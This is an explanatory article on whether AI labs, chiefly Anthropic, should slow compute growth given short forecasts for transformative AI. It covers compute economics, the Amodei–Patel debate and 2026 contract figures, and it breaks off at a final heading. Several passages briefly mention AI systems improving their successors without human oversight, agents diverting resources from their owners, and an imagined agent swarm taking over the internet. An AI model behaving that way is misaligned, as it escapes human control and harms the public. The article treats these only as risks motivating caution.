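# Should an AI lab slow its compute growth if it expects transformative AI soon?

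## What does it mean for an AI lab to slow its compute growth?

AI labs are companies that train models at or near the frontier, the highest capability any model has reached. They buy compute, the computing capacity on which they train models and run them for customers. More compute has been a main source of better models for years, so how fast a lab adds compute and how fast it turns that compute into new models affect both its finances and how soon very powerful AI arrives. A lab may slow down because it fears running out of money, or because it fears that its models will become dangerous before anyone knows how to control them.

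Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acted on both fears within a single year. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about an apparent contradiction. Amodei had a hunch that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one or two years, and Patel took his full range to be one to three. Yet Amodei also said Anthropic was spending somewhat less on compute than some rivals, and he had earlier called its approach more responsible than theirs. Patel objected that such a data centre would earn trillions of dollars, so anyone who expects one should want the largest they can get.

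*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) compared the $50 billion Anthropic had announced for American data centres with the $200 billion Amazon planned to spend in 2026 alone. Amazon also builds capacity to rent to others, including Anthropic, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Amodei said Anthropic was buying similar amounts to the biggest players.

In November 2026 he announced a different kind of slowdown. Anthropic had delayed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks for safety reasons.

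### What compute is and how a lab divides it

Compute consists of specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the power that runs them. People measure a training run by the number of operations it uses, and a lab's total capacity in money or gigawatts of power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were 8.95 billion dollars in the first half of 2026, up from 2.33 billion a year earlier.

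Amodei told Patel that he estimated a gigawatt of capacity costs 10 to 15 billion dollars a year. He guessed that the whole industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that the figure was tripling every year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. That much capacity would cost 3 to 4.5 trillion dollars a year. Amodei was doing the sums in his head, so they are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

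With growth that fast, a lab can slow down and still expand quickly. Suppose two labs start with the same compute, and one triples it each year while the other doubles it. After two years, the faster lab has nine times its original compute and the slower lab has four times, less than half as much as the faster lab.

A lab's research compute goes to training new models and running the experiments that show how to train them. The rest goes to inference, which means running finished models to answer customers' requests. Amodei offered a simplified model in which each use takes half. A lab pays 100 billion dollars a year for compute, uses 50 billion of it to serve customers who pay 150 billion, spends the other 50 billion on training, and keeps 50 billion as profit. The lab chooses its total compute in advance, and demand then determines the split. If more customers come than the lab expected,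 it has less compute left for research but makes more profit. If fewer come, it has plenty of compute for research but loses money.

Anthropic's accounts only loosely fit that picture. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, serving customers took at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent. Over the same period, Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. If demand alone determined the split, customers would presumably have received a larger share, so management seems to reserve a good deal of compute for research by choice. This evidence is imperfect because the 66 percent is partly the outlet's estimate and includes the staff's own use of Claude, and because Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its compute.

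Amodei said that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A lab therefore decides in 2026 what it will be able to train and sell in 2027 or 2028, before it knows how good its models will be or how many customers it will have. The decision is hard to reverse. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that about 80 percent of Anthropic's planned compute spending could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use.

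### Transformative AI, and when people expect it

Transformative AI is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that skilled people do and that has correspondingly large economic effects. One version is Amodei's "country of geniuses", in which models equal or surpass Nobel Prize winners in intellect, can use the tools that people use for digital work, and can act on the physical world through those tools. The capability and the economic effects may not arrive together. Amodei was far more certain about the capability than about when large revenues would follow.

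In 2026, predictions of when transformative AI will arrive range from the next year or two to after 2035. Amodei told Patel in February that his hunch was one to two years. He gave a 90 percent chance that the "country of geniuses" will exist within ten years, and thought it crazy to deny that it would come by 2035. He added that in a sane world this denial would be outside the mainstream, conceding that it is not outside it now. Patel thought the goal was hard and a long way off.

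Amodei and Patel differ over how far success in some kinds of work carries over to others. AI models improve quickly where a computer can check the result, as in programming. Amodei said he had a little doubt about work that is harder to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or making a fundamental scientific discovery, though he already saw skills carrying over to it from work that is easy to check. Patel replied that each time researchers remove an obstacle, they discover another human ability that the models lack, and he saw no reason to think they were close to finding the last one.

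Evidence from later in the year favours the faster view. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the change. This does not settle the matter, because Patel and Amodei disagree least about well-specified tasks.

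### Five ways to slow down

A lab can reserve less capacity, start a pretraining run later, cap its research compute, keep a finished model out of its own research, or delay the model's public release. Only reserving less capacity literally slows compute growth. The other measures leave the chips on order and change how the lab uses them. For example, Anthropic postponed its training run in the autumn of 2026 while it held contracts for new chips that Tom's Hardware estimated at roughly $800 billion.

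**Reserving less capacity** limits the compute a lab has for training and serving models one to two years later. It changes nothing before then, because the lab's current compute comes from purchases it made long ago. The limit doesn't apply specifically to research, so a lab that is short of chips can turn customers away and keep training. Researchers can also still find ways to get more out of each chip. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, took less pretraining compute than the model before it. Researchers had found ways to get more performance from the same amount of compute.

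**Starting a pretraining run later** delays one model and whatever the lab would have built on it. Pretraining is the first and largest training run of a new model, in which it learns patterns from a huge body of data. Later stages of training turn it into a usable product. Anthropic moved the start of its next run from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei gives two main purposes for the delay. The first is to guard the model's weights, the files of numbers that hold what it has learned and that a thief could run elsewhere. The second is to improve its alignment, or how closely its behaviour matches what its makers intend.

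During such a delay, a lab can keep using its chips for other work. Anthropic continued smaller experiments, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged these would make up for some of the lost time, though by no means all of it. Epoch's Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025, so postponing a run of that size frees a very large amount of compute. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might spend the six weeks on further training of models it had already pretrained, as part of its normal cycle. Amodei's statement does not rule that out.

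**A research compute cap** limits the total compute a lab may spend on advancing AI capabilities. It is broader than delaying a single training run, because the lab cannot move the chips to another capability project. The lab can still serve customers, and it can continue safety research if the cap exempts it. If a cap had held Anthropic's training, research and internal use to half of its compute in the first half of 2026, spending on those uses would have fallen by roughly a quarter, from at least $5.93 billion to about $4.5 billion. The freed compute could have gone to customers the company was unable to serve, so a cap can raise revenue in the short run. Outsiders would also find it hard to distinguish a cap from an ordinary surge in demand, which likewise leaves less compute for research. Someone also has to decide which uses count toward the cap. An engineer who uses Claude to write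 billing software, for example, is using compute internally without advancing any model.

**Keeping a finished model out of the lab's own research** limits recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable AI models in a loop that may speed up. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), a hostile commentary, quotes Amodei's description of the range of ways models can contribute. At one end, labs have for years used models for chores such as writing data-filtering code. At the other end, which no model has reached, each model would build its successor with no human taking part or understanding the process.

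As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait on every frontier lab, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Teknófilo's *Anthropic retrasa el entrenamiento de su próxima IA para mejorar su seguridad* explains the purpose with the example that a new model might discover a faster way to train its successor. If the lab applied the discovery at once, researchers would have less time to learn the new model's limitations. During the wait, the new model may still do safety work once Anthropic judges it safe for internal use, and older models may still help with capability research. The rule also depends on distinguishing safety research from capability research, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech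 Trenches, points out that Anthropic decides for itself which is which.

**Delaying public release** keeps a model from customers and from anyone who would misuse it, but the lab can still use it. Anthropic held back a model named Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so, according to Tech Trenches.

But an unreleased model can also speed up the development of the next one. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts a 2024 claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus but kept it private. Anthropic reportedly used it to generate training data and to judge the answers of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which improved significantly as a result. The suggested reason for not releasing Opus was that large models are expensive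 to run. If the claim is right, Anthropic's research moved faster even though the public saw no new Opus model.

### Two senses of "responsible"

When Amodei called Anthropic's compute purchases responsible, he meant financially prudent. He told Patel that the word referred to whether a company had worked through the risks, not to the absolute amount, and he had the impression that some rivals had "not written down the spreadsheet". A lab that is irresponsible in this sense buys capacity it cannot pay for, and its shareholders and lenders are the first to lose money.

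The word can also mean safe for the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that the work of preventing harm can keep up. He calls this pacing, and says that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated that he considers stopping or pausing AI development neither feasible nor desirable. In this sense of the word, the concern is that a mistake would harm people who have no stake in the company. In the September essay, for example, he imagines a swarm of AI agents that takes over the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

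Labs also use "scaling" in this sense when they speak of responsible scaling. A responsible scaling policy is a lab's published set of rules for which safeguards it must have in place, given the capabilities of its models. If a model becomes dangerous enough to need safeguards the lab does not yet have, the rules may require the lab to hold back its release or further training.

A lab can be cautious about spending on compute without being cautious about safety, or the other way around. A lab with modest compute contracts may use every spare chip to make its models more capable as fast as it can, while a lab with vast contracts may delay a training run until its security is good enough. If customers guaranteed to pay for ten times as much compute, a lab would lose most of its financial reason to buy less, but the danger from the models it could train on that compute would remain.

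## If transformative AI is near, why not buy as much compute as possible?

Two months before the interview with Patel, Amodei publicly complained that some AI companies were "YOLOing", slang for staking everything on one bet. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reports that he felt confident about the technology but uneasy about the economics. A company could be right about AI and still get into serious trouble because its timing was slightly off. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025), he calls this a "real dilemma" because nobody knows how fast the economic value of AI will grow.

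Patel thought such caution suited a more moderate forecast than Amodei's. Amodei replied that his spending was consistent with his forecast, because a model's abilities and a lab's income grow at different speeds.

### Why revenue may lag behind capability

The diffusion lag is the time between when an AI capability first exists and when it earns large revenue across the economy. Amodei told Patel that the lag could be one or two years, and that he could stretch his estimate to five, though he doubted it would take that long. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly.

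Amodei's main example was medicine. Soon after it is built, an AI might work out how to cure a disease, but someone must then test the drug, manufacture it and get regulators to approve it. Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and polio survives in remote places about 50 years after a vaccine became available. Amodei regards polio as the hardest case and expects most uses of AI to spread more easily.

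Large companies also take time to adopt AI. A single programmer can start using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, immediately. In a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, and managers have to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Amodei said that large companies were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt software, but many months later than start-ups.

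Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model cannot do the job. An AI can read a company's whole message archive in minutes, its copies can share what they learn, and an employer needs to vet only one of them. Hiring a person is slower and riskier, yet employers pay people around $50 trillion a year. If AI could do the same work, he argued, companies should adopt it more readily than they hire people.

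That is a good reason to expect the lag to shrink as models improve, because a better model can do more to integrate itself into a company, though it does less to shorten delays caused by regulators, factories or a customer's legal department. Anthropic's sales are consistent with both men's views. Sales grew about tenfold a year for three years, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't really understand the risks* (2026) puts them at an annual rate of $14 billion in early 2026. Few products spread so fast, but $14 billion is less than a thirtieth of one percent of the wages Patel had in mind.

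### What happens to a lab that guesses wrong

Amodei gave an example in which a lab has revenue of $10 billion a year at the beginning of 2026. If revenue kept growing tenfold each year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A lab that trusted the trend could order $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027, which would commit it to $5 trillion over the five-year contract Amodei assumed. The table compares that order with what the lab would earn if growth were slower or came later.

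| Revenue growth | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Yearly shortfall against $1 trillion of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | none |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

At fivefold growth, the lab would be ruined despite being one of the fastest-growing companies in history, because its shortfall would be 75 times its revenue when it signed the contract. Waiting for sales to catch up would also be expensive. If revenue started a year late and then grew at a constant rate from $100 billion to $1 trillion during 2028, the lab would take in about $390 billion that year and owe $1 trillion.

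For scale, the 2026 spending plans Ma lists for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta total at most $520 billion, and all three have large businesses besides AI. Amodei also pointed out that suppliers could not fill some of the orders Patel had in mind. He said $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027 "can't be produced" because the world does not have that much.

Amodei added that a lab that had bought $1 trillion of compute would go bankrupt even with $800 billion of revenue. This part of the example is harsher than necessary, because a lab that pays $1 trillion to earn $1 trillion has no margin even when its forecast is perfect. In his simplified accounts, $100 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, a lab expecting $1 trillion of revenue would buy about $670 billion of compute and would survive on $800 billion of revenue. But if revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold,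 the lab would still fall more than $400 billion short every year, and the main danger is that nobody can tell in advance which growth rate to expect.

A lab that had bought too much compute could try to rent out the surplus. That might work if only its own sales had disappointed, but if AI revenue were late across the industry, its competitors would be trying to do the same. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) compares the problem to the overbuilding of telecom fibre in the early 2000s. The cables eventually proved useful, but often too late and with the wrong financing. Data centres carry a further risk because new chips may make their equipment obsolete before the owners have paid for it.

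### The newsvendor rule

Operations research has a standard model for buying stock before knowing demand. A newspaper seller orders copies in the morning and cannot return the unsold ones. Each copy costs *c* and sells for *p*. Another copy is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it, multiplied by *p*, exceeds *c*. The seller should therefore stop at the quantity that demand has a probability of *c/p* of exceeding, which is the (*p* − *c*)/*p* quantile of demand.

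In Amodei's stylised lab, each dollar of compute supports $1.50 of revenue. Since (1.5 − 1)/1.5 is one third, the lab should buy enough compute to meet the 33rd percentile of demand, which will leave it short two times out of three. The lab accepts this because an extra dollar of compute gains 50 cents if customers use it and loses the whole dollar if they don't.

Later in the interview, Patel asked whether Anthropic was systematically underinvesting, since it had told investors that it planned to be profitable from 2028 and Amodei had explained that labs make profits when they underestimate demand. Amodei said no, and that demand was hard to predict. Under the newsvendor rule, a lab with these margins should expect to run short more often than not, so regular shortages would not prove that it had made a bad decision.

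The rule also gives a rough budget for the bankruptcy example. Suppose that revenue at the end of 2027 could be anything from $250 billion to $1 trillion, with every figure equally likely. The 33rd percentile is $500 billion, and earning that much takes about $330 billion of compute a year. If equal percentage steps are equally likely instead, the budget is about $265 billion. These odds are invented, so the result shows only that a lab can take the possibility of $1 trillion in revenue seriously and still sensibly buy only about $330 billion of compute a year.

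The simple rule counts every lost dollar equally, but a bankrupt lab also loses everything it would have earned later. Amodei described a separate test for this risk. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*, Anthropic wants to be confident that it can pay for its compute even in the 10th percentile scenario, where only a tenth of outcomes are worse. This is less demanding than selling all of the compute, because a lab with good margins can cover its bills even with a good deal of capacity idle. That is why Amodei told the December audience that his margins determine how much buffer he has.

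In the illustration, revenue at the 10th percentile is $325 billion, so a lab with no other costs or savings can afford about as much compute as it would buy under the newsvendor rule. The two amounts differ more when the worst outcomes are worse. If revenue could be as low as $100 billion, the lab would buy about $270 billion of compute under the newsvendor rule but only $190 billion under the solvency test.

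Other changes raise the percentile. If the lab counts only the half of its compute that serves customers, each dollar supports $3 of revenue and the rule gives the 67th percentile. That would be right for a lab that could add customers without spending more on research. Unsold capacity also keeps some value, because researchers can use it. Customers who are turned away may switch to a rival permanently. If those losses cost the lab an extra 50 cents for each dollar of missing capacity, the rule would give the 50th percentile instead of the 33rd.

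OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, judges in CIOL's *Let the market decide* that having too little compute is a more significant and more likely risk to OpenAI than having too much. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) also describes underinvestment as a substantial and often overlooked danger to AI firms. So labs that agree about when transformative AI will arrive could still buy very different amounts of compute, depending on their margins, their savings and how easily their customers leave.

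### What another dollar of research buys

In Amodei's simplified example, a lab uses half its compute for research. Patel asked why a lab that expected fast progress wouldn't give up its profit and spend more on research. Amodei answered that research compute has logarithmic returns. Each time a lab multiplies its training compute by the same factor, its models improve by roughly the same amount. He said that other companies had published results showing this pattern on mathematics contests and that Anthropic saw it across a wide variety of tasks.

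In symbols, performance is *a* + *b* log *C*, where *C* is compute and *a* and *b* are constants. The gain from one more unit of compute is then proportional to 1/*C*. A lab that spends $50 billion a year on research gets a tenth as much from its next dollar as one that spends $5 billion. Raising the budget from $50 billion to $70 billion multiplies compute by 1.4, which improves performance as much as going from $5 billion to $7 billion. Amodei suggested that the extra $20 billion might do more good if spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

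He expected the share of compute spent on research to settle somewhere between none and all, and chose half for convenience. A lab has to keep training or it would fall behind and lose its customers, and it has to serve those customers to raise the money for next year's compute.

Patel replied that even diminishing returns on a genius could be quite high. The logarithm describes test performance, and a small improvement in performance may be enormously valuable. A model that can almost run a research project alone still needs a person to work with it, but a slightly better one may not.

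Amodei's answer has another gap. Logarithmic returns apply to training a better model, but the "country of geniuses" also needs compute to run. Twice as many chips can run about twice as many copies of a finished model, which may be worth nearly twice as much if they have enough useful work to do. Diminishing returns to training are therefore a much stronger reason to limit the research budget than to limit the number of copies.

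### The case for buying more

When Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would bring substantially more than spending $300 billion, Patel answered, "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is." Amodei conceded there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

OpenAI somewhat resembled this hypothetical competitor. The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* describes deals for more than 20 gigawatts, far beyond what OpenAI could then finance. The trillion was the total cost rather than a yearly bill, so the gamble was smaller than the one in Amodei's example. If revenue arrives early, a lab that made this bet will have more compute than its cautious rivals just when compute is worth most. If it arrives late, those rivals may be able to rent the bankrupt lab's data centres cheaply.

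*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) treats AI training as an arms race in which firms have an incentive to overinvest just to stay ahead. Each firm's purchase may make sense given what the others are doing, while together they spend more than is efficient. Patel's point is therefore a strong argument about what a single lab should do but a weaker one about how much the industry should build.

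He also asked why a lab with real geniuses would have to wait for customers. If a bank or a drug company did not want to hire them, they could start their own companies. He said he would happily spend $5 trillion on compute to run a country of human geniuses. Drug trials would delay them less than Amodei feared, because most trials fail because the drug does not work, and geniuses would presumably design better drugs. They could also improve AI itself, which requires no customers.

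Amodei agreed that trials would speed up, though again not infinitely. New companies would still need licences, laboratories and buyers, so founding them would shorten the diffusion lag but not remove it. The suggestion about AI research is harder to answer, because that work needs little besides compute. Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months earlier, and he expected the effect to keep growing. But better models bring in no revenue until someone buys their services, so a lab that put all its geniuses to work on AI research would still need investors to cover its data centre bills in the meantime.

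Patel's last objection was that even if the geniuses took the full three years, a lab should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029. Amodei said he expected the whole industry to be spending several trillion dollars a year by then, which was exactly what Patel predicted. Patel replied that this was the industry's total and that Anthropic's own share looked much smaller. He suggested 10 gigawatts for 2027 or 2028, or about $100 billion a year. Amodei said the numbers were too small but would not give the real ones.

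Amodei expects the industry to end up with three or perhaps four main companies. If they split the industry's projected 300 gigawatts equally, each would pay between $750 billion and $1.5 trillion a year in 2029. He therefore seems to expect labs to buy roughly the same amount in 2029 that he thought would be ruinous to order for the end of 2027. This is only a projection, and it counts capacity that other companies will use, but it suggests he doesn't think the technology is distant.

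Patel still felt that Amodei's outlook was compatible with AI being ten years away from generating trillions. Amodei rejected that. In his slowest plausible case, the country of geniuses arrives in 2028, when industry revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions by 2030.

### Economic models that favour far more investment

In some economic models, the best level of AI investment is far higher than what any lab spends. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the world economy. Investment in chips and research produces more compute and better algorithms, which allow AI to do a larger share of human tasks. These "digital workers" raise output, and part of that output pays for more AI. The model finds the investment path that maximizes the value of people's consumption over time.

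On that path, investment in compute may exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level when Epoch released the model. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. The reason resembles Patel's. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating their work a little sooner would justify enormous spending in advance.

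Potlogea and Ho then assumed an even chance that AI could never do more than 30 percent of tasks, and they let the model's investors ignore part of the benefit their research brings to others. Optimal investment fell from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, still far above actual investment. Within the model, uncertainty about the technology therefore does not explain why real investment is so low.

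The results are not precise advice. With its standard settings, the model predicts that the world economy will grow by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, asked in its subtitle whether Epoch was hallucinating. Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain the gap between the model and actual spending, and conceded that investors might see something the model leaves out.

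Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who reviewed the model for Epoch, thought its assumptions effectively ignored AI that works much faster or better than people. He found even its more extreme scenarios less aggressive than his own median forecast. If he is right, the potential gains from investment are even larger.

For a lab deciding how much compute to buy, the size of the gains matters less than who makes the investment decisions. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a model in which a single "social planner" makes them all. The planner has no competitors and cannot go bankrupt, and the whole world's gains count as its return. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge the criticism that the model does not explicitly include how technology spreads through the economy. The model therefore leaves out both the diffusion lag and the risk of bankruptcy, on which Amodei's argument depends.

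The economist Ben Golub, another of Epoch's reviewers, notes that a sufficiently complete market would reach the planner's result if research had no side effects on others. In a complete market, a lab could insure itself against transformative AI arriving a year late, but Amodei told Patel that no such hedge exists. Under the same forecast, a compute purchase can therefore be good for the world economy but reckless for the lab making it.

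Other models do not necessarily favour spending so much at the start. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), the best rate of AI investment first falls as new ideas become harder to find, then rises in the long run as automation spreads.

### Do belief and spending fit together?

Amodei's stated odds don't justify buying as much compute as possible. He was 90 percent confident that what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center would arrive within ten years, but he described his guess of one to three years as a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing". Under the newsvendor rule with his margins, compute is worth buying only if there is at least a two-thirds chance that customers will pay for it. If trillion-dollar demand depends on the geniuses arriving, an even chance is not enough, and any delay in adoption would weaken the case further. Someone who was 90 percent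 sure of the geniuses within two years, and expected them to earn money at once, should have bought far more.

Patel largely accepted Amodei's purchases. He said Amodei's conclusion made a lot of sense to him, but only because Patel thought the country of geniuses was still a long way off. He doubted that Amodei's behaviour was evidence of a short forecast. He was right, because the same spending would suit someone who expected the geniuses much later, so we cannot infer from it which forecast a lab's leader privately holds.

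Amodei probably relied too much on slow diffusion in his argument. He also told Patel that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it. Investors would know it too, and many would presumably lend to a lab whose revenue was only a year or two away. A delay in the technology itself is more dangerous, because the lab would have bills to pay and nothing to show its lenders. Amodei raised this risk too when he asked what would happen if the geniuses came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027.

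His defence will become harder to sustain if Anthropic's orders stay modest, because revenue in the trillions before 2030 would require labs to order capacity on a similar scale by about 2028. Anthropic later signed much larger contracts during 2026.

None of these calculations includes the danger that AI might pose to the public. The cost in the newsvendor rule is what the lab spends on compute, and the ruin in Amodei's example is the lab's bankruptcy. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes the same omission in a formal model. In the model, owners allow for what their own AI agents may divert from them, but each owner treats the risk shared by everyone as fixed and adds capacity until the cost of one more unit equals the extra dividends it will bring.

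The case for much larger investment also leaves out effects on the rest of society. Golub points out that the people who control AI research neither receive all the benefits nor bear all the harms of their work, and that slowing development may be good for society. Potlogea and Ho say their case for more investment has to be weighed against the harm AI development may do to others, which their $25 trillion figure leaves out.

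## How much compute have the labs bought, and what has caution cost?

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had committed to at least $55 billion of future compute purchases, according to Tom's Hardware. By autumn 2026 those commitments had reached about $314 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, and leases and newer deals brought the total close to $900 billion. The company ran short of compute between those dates, which makes the year a test of Amodei's argument for cautious buying.

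### The shortage of 2026

In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs, Google's AI chips. The deal, worth tens of billions of dollars, was to supply more than a gigawatt of computing capacity in 2026, according to cash.ch's *Anthropic sichert sich Google-Rechenleistung für mehrere Milliarden*. Reuters had reported that month that Anthropic expected its annual rate of sales to reach $9 billion in 2025 and more than $20 billion in 2026.

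Sales grew much faster than that. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year, or about 78 percent a quarter. It grew 132 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 144 percent in the second, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari*. Sustained for a full year, those rates would multiply revenue by about 29 and 35. By the third quarter Anthropic was taking in $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year, more than three times the $20 billion.

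In April, Claude Code users were reaching their usage caps sooner than they expected, and Anthropic called the shortage a top priority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026). Nvidia chip rental prices had risen about 48 percent in a few months.

Anthropic responded with much larger orders. In April it committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. In May it turned to SpaceX, whose AI division makes the competing Grok models. SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), gives the price as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or roughly $45 billion in all. The two companies kept enlarging the deal, and by October Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrived in December, and up to $120.5 billion by 2029, according to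 Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

Anthropic still needed more compute, and it used $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, according to the company's explanation quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That was about half of its compute bill for the quarter. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that Anthropic expects to use even more short-term compute in the near future.

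### What the totals count

Anthropic filed a public prospectus on 26 October, ahead of its stock market listing, but left the total of its commitments blank. Journalists calculated their own totals, but they counted different things. The company published its figure a week later.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Agreements with compute providers, lasting from one to 20 years |
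| At least $518 billion | Expected spending over a decade, from an earlier confidential prospectus |
| $782–807 billion | Outside sums of the contracts named in October, mixing minimums, maximums and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases, published on 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | The same total, updated on 10 November |

The increase from $417 billion to $895.4 billion within a week therefore reflects wider counting much more than new orders. The date of the smaller figure is also doubtful. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a report in Fortune, dates those agreements to the end of 2025, before Anthropic signed the Amazon and SpaceX deals described above. The $567 billion in the headline is the $417 billion plus up to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic has reserved for 2028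 to 2031. IBTimes UK warns against treating the $518 billion and $807 billion estimates as interchangeable.

Even Anthropic's own total could be higher or lower than what it ends up paying. It leaves out the reserved Google chips and more than $20 billion of expected purchases from the chipmaker AMD, because those deals have no fixed price. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the total also includes about $213.8 billion that either depends on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining finance, or belongs to contracts that a party can end.

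The payments also stretch over nearly two decades. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The rest is due from 2031 to 2045. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) notes that some of the company's power agreements last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases.

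### Can Anthropic pay?

The bill for the first 12 months roughly equals a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. In Amodei's bankruptcy example, the lab ordered compute with a yearly cost of a hundred times its current revenue. Anthropic's actual bet is far smaller relative to revenue, though it could still go wrong.

Quarterly revenue growth fell to 47 percent in the third quarter. At that rate, revenue would grow a little less than fivefold in a year, close to the rate that ruined the lab in the example. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic's revenue over the next four quarters would be $193.6 billion if growth stayed at 47 percent, but only $81.7 billion if growth kept falling as steeply as it just had. In the slower case, the compute Anthropic has committed to buy would take 85 percent of revenue, before salaries, sales costs or any further short-term compute.

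Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The rising cost of compute is a better reason for concern. Compute took 58 cents of every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the previous quarter, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

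Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and in November it sold $26 billion of shares privately to business partners, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its public offering brought in about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. These sums total about $237 billion, a little over half of what these bills come to by the end of 2030.

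Customers must supply most of the rest, and few have promised to. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. But Observer reports that existing business customers spent about nine times as much in the third quarter as a year earlier. Even so, Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments.

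### Was it a mistake to buy less in 2025?

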